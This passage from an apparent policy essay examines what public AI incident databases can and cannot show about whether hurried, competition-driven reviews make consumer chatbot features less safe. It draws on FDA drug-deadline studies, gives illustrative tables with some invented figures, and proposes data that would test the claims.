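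A related objection is that such duties favour large firms. This is plausible, though no published study appears to have measured it for chatbots. If the paperwork for all three places took 120 hours, the supermarket's four reviewers could finish it in a week, while a start-up whose only engineer could spare ten hours a week would need 12 weeks. The EU's lower limit on fines for small companies doesn't reduce this work, and SB 243 has no exemption for small operators. But small companies made several of the worst AI toys, so exempting them would remove the duty where children may need it most.

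The two objections also conflict, because independent audits would have made SB 243 harder to satisfy with paperwork but would probably have cost a start-up far more than self-reporting will. Legislators could get more evidence at a modest cost by requiring every company to answer a few of the FTC's questions before launch, including which version it tested, how, against what threshold, and who approved the release. A small company that had done this work could answer in two pages, while a company that hadn't would have to admit it or put a false statement on record.

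## What the incident record can show about speed and safety, up to December 2026

A supermarket in the UK, the EU or California does not have to report a dangerous answer from its assistant to a public register. The public record of AI failures comes mostly from the news. It is a good source of examples but a poor measure of risk, and it contains almost no information about how long anyone reviewed a feature before release.

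### How a failure gets into the record

The best-known list of incidents is the AI Incident Database, to which anyone can submit a case. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) describes starting the project in late 2018 because the aviation and nuclear power industries learn from shared records of their failures, while AI companies kept repeating each other's mistakes. The editors accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, so a claim from a lawsuit can enter the database years before a court rules on it.

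In mid-November 2026, the newest entries had ID numbers as high as 1828. IDs are not a count, so the number of incidents may be slightly different. McGregor's *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) gives a much larger figure, but that figure counts news articles and other documents, and one incident can have dozens of them.

The number of new entries depends partly on how the editors spend their time. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries for May to July, up 36% from 109 in the previous roundup. But Atherton, who edits the database, had worked backwards through local news from Kosovo and older reports of chatbot harms, and warns readers not to treat such clusters of entries as a measure of how often harm occurred.

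The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is far larger, with about 18,935 entries in November 2026. The OECD collects news stories automatically and uses language models to sort them. The monitor includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet. Earlier in 2026, hazards made up more than a third of entries. Recent entries include Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre parts and a forecast of job losses in Germany.

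Automatic collection also produces duplicates, because the software may treat two articles about one event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

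Stanford HAI reports 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. It takes its annual count from the AI Incident Database, so its figures are not separate evidence of a rise. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) also starts from that database and uses language models to classify the entries, so all three organisations can report the same increase from the same articles.

### Deploying companies in the record

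Few studies separate companies that deploy AI from those that build it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) does so for the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in almost 45% of them, and neither the builder nor the deployer was known in 9.4%. The rest include cases where different organisations built and deployed the system, and cases where only one of the two was known.

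One of their typical cases is a business that deploys another company's language model, as Snap did with My AI. They found no official response to any incident of this type, and only five voluntary official statements by a developer or deployer in the whole database. Those statements promised improvement without explaining what the organisation had learned or would change. The database records that the eating disorder charity NEDA's chatbot gave diet advice, but not how many hours anyone had spent testing it.

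Large technology companies had built or deployed the system in 35% of the incidents. Journalists may pay more attention to famous companies, but these companies also have far more users than most, and the two explanations can't be separated using the database.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps that a failure has to pass before it appears in a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record and tell someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its rules. To take invented percentages, if a famous chatbot's failures had an 80% chance of passing each step, about 26% would reach the database. At 50% a step, which might be closer for a small retailer, fewer than 2% would. A modest difference at each step can therefore make one company's failures about 17 times as likely to appear as another's.

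Stanford HAI's survey of business leaders suggests that the databases miss many incidents. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of the organisations surveyed reported AI incidents, and among those, the share reporting three to five rose from 30% to 50%. If 8% of just 10,000 organisations worldwide had an incident in 2025, that would be 800 organisations, more than twice the database's total for that year. However, the respondents may not be typical, and they may have counted failures that outsiders would never notice.

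### The missing denominator

Suppose the database contains ten incidents from companies that review features quickly and ten from companies that review them slowly. The two groups look equally safe. Whether they are depends on figures that the database does not have, such as these invented ones:

| | Quick reviews | Slow reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 10 |
| Features released | 100 | 1,000 |
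| Recorded incidents per 100 features | 10 | 1 |
| Conversations | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Recorded incidents per 100 million conversations | 1 | 10 |
| Share of incidents that reach the database | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 |
| Actual incidents per 100 features | 20 | 20 |

Features that went through slow reviews appear ten times safer than those that went through fast reviews when incidents are counted per feature, but ten times more dangerous when they are counted per conversation. After a correction for unreported incidents, the two groups have the same rate per feature. The same 20 entries in the incident record are consistent with all of these comparisons.

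The database also has no record of features that passed review and worked well, or of features that a reviewer stopped. On its own, it therefore can't show whether hurried reviews make incidents more likely. If 90% of the features in the database had received a hurried review, but so had 90% of all features, those with hurried reviews would be no more likely than the rest to appear in the database.

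Self-driving cars are one of the few products with good data on both incidents and use, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database's monthly record since 2019. The correlation was only 0.123, so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months. Some of the mismatch may arise because the database also covers crashes outside California, but a researcher who used it to follow collisions in the state would have learned very little.

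The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat between late 2020 and late 2024. Incidents per mile driven appeared to fall, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer. The difference between the two measures does show that the choice of denominator can change the apparent trend.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to make a similar estimate for chatbots. They combined OpenAI's published figures on conversations about suicide and self-harm with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots:

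| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with such a reply | 60% | 33% |

The number of database entries rose sixfold while the estimated failure rate fell by almost half. Even so, an estimated 1.6 million more conversations went wrong. These estimates are rough because the researchers had to assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. When they allowed for errors in their figures, their model gave only a 59% probability that use had grown while the harm per conversation had fallen.

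Another reason for caution is that, according to the OECD's own website, incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI, even though they seem to be getting more attention.

### Whether competition shortens review

The common claim that competition makes AI features less safe combines three claims: that rivals' launches set a company's release date, that a fixed date shortens the review, and that a shorter review lets more failures through. Each can be true without the next. Someone who is 70% confident in the first, and 70% confident in each later claim if the earlier ones hold, should be about 34% confident in all three.

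There is good evidence that some executives feel pressure from rivals. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Grant and Weise, *New York Times*, 2023) quotes an internal email in which Microsoft executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. The email shows what one executive wanted, but not how Microsoft chose any launch date or whether it cut any testing.

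Launches that come close together are weaker evidence of competitive pressure. When a vendor releases a much better model, many companies can build features that were impractical before, so they may launch at the same time without reacting to one another. Snap's explanation that it had waited for OpenAI's technology to improve fits this account. Apple and Mattel also had competitors with AI products, but both took longer than they had planned or than their rivals did. Competition therefore does not force every company to launch quickly, although a start-up with one product may have less choice.

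Most of the evidence that fixed launch dates shorten safety reviews comes from people inside companies. Staff interviewed for studies of AI ethics work said that reviews began late and that launch dates took priority over them. Snap's case is consistent with this. It held its risk meetings in the last three working days before launch, and, according to Utah, managers called the release "reckless". But nobody knows how long Snap would have tested the chatbot without rivals. A company can also do a short review because it underestimates the risk or has too few reviewers.

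The measurements are better for the software company that told its engineers to double their output, though the pressure there came from an internal target. People reviewed a smaller share of the company's code changes, but developers did not later reverse a larger share. This is some evidence against the third claim, at least for ordinary code.

When safety tests find no failures, halving the number of tests doubles the failure rate that a team cannot rule out, which supports the third claim. But this assumes tests of the same quality, and a short review of the right risks may prevent more harm than a long one that misses them. No published study appears to have compared the length of safety reviews with later failures across a large number of consumer AI features.

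### What drug approvals suggest

The closest comparison with good data comes from medicine. Under a 1992 law, drug companies began paying fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return agreed to decide on most new drugs by fixed deadlines. Decisions then bunched in the weeks before those deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times.

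| Later problem | Odds ratio for approvals just before a deadline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New warning of the most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2% of the other drugs were eventually withdrawn (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of the drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. The confidence interval for that share would run from 2.6% to 36%. It is wide because safety withdrawals are rare, so a few drugs in the wrong group could change the result considerably.

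FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the same journal and said their own analysis did not support the finding. The researchers revised their data and stood by their main conclusion. In a 2012 study, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. But these drugs may have been harder to judge. If the FDA approved the straightforward ones early and argued over the others until time ran out, some of the extra problems would have come from the drugs rather than the deadline.

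The study also measured the effect of a deadline, not of a short review. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last week before the deadline had often been under review for longer than those it approved months early. The result fits the idea that people make worse decisions when a deadline is close. That could apply to Snap's last three working days, but it does not mean that adding weeks to the schedule will make a feature safe if the company still leaves the difficult decisions to the end.

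The size of the effect should not be applied to chatbots. The FDA is an outside reviewer that can refuse approval, and it receives results from human trials before it decides. A consumer company usually reviews its own feature, with much less evidence, so a deadline could be more harmful. But the company can often correct a chatbot within hours, whereas a drug may injure thousands of patients before anyone recognises the danger.

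### The data that would test the claims

Carpenter and colleagues could do their study because the FDA keeps a list of every drug it approves, with dates. Nothing similar exists for AI features. A useful dataset would include every feature that the participating companies planned, even those they cancelled, and would record:

- when the company set the launch date, who set it and why
- when rivals released similar features
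- the hours of review and number of test conversations, and how many came in the last week
- the problems that reviewers found, and which ones the company fixed before launch
- the number of conversations after launch, and the number of serious failures under one shared definition

Researchers could use the first two items to test whether competition from rivals determines the launch date, and the third to test whether a date set that way reduces the review. They could then use the last two to see whether features with less review failed more often per million conversations.

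Companies that hurry may also be careless in other ways, so a link between speed and failures would not show that speed caused them. Vendors' dates for retiring models could help, because they force many customers to re-test their products on a schedule that neither the customers nor their rivals chose. When OpenAI retires a model, it could give a random half of its smaller customers an extra month. If those customers tested more and had fewer failures than the others, the extra time would be the most likely reason.

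A study comparing the failure rates of hurried features and others would have to be large. If 10% of hurried features and 5% of the others later had a serious failure, researchers would need about 430 features in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. (With failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number per group is roughly 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².) Few consumer companies release that many AI features, so several would have to pool their records.

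McGregor explains why companies are reluctant to disclose incidents. A frank account of what went wrong helps engineers, but it also helps anyone suing the company, and a court can order the company to hand it over. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This might lead to more repairs, but it could also leave injured customers with less evidence. McGregor suggests that governments start by collecting reports of security incidents, which companies are more used to sharing. That would be easier politically, but it would miss most of the failures that matter for a shopping assistant, because a wrong answer about whether a food contains nuts, for example, is not a security breach.

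Careful companies have a reason to support wider reporting. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, McGregor argues that without good government statistics, even the most responsible company will get the blame for harm that the least responsible one causes. The FTC's 2025 orders already cover many of the right details, but they went to seven companies, which is too few for a study of this kind. The FTC could send the same questions to several hundred.
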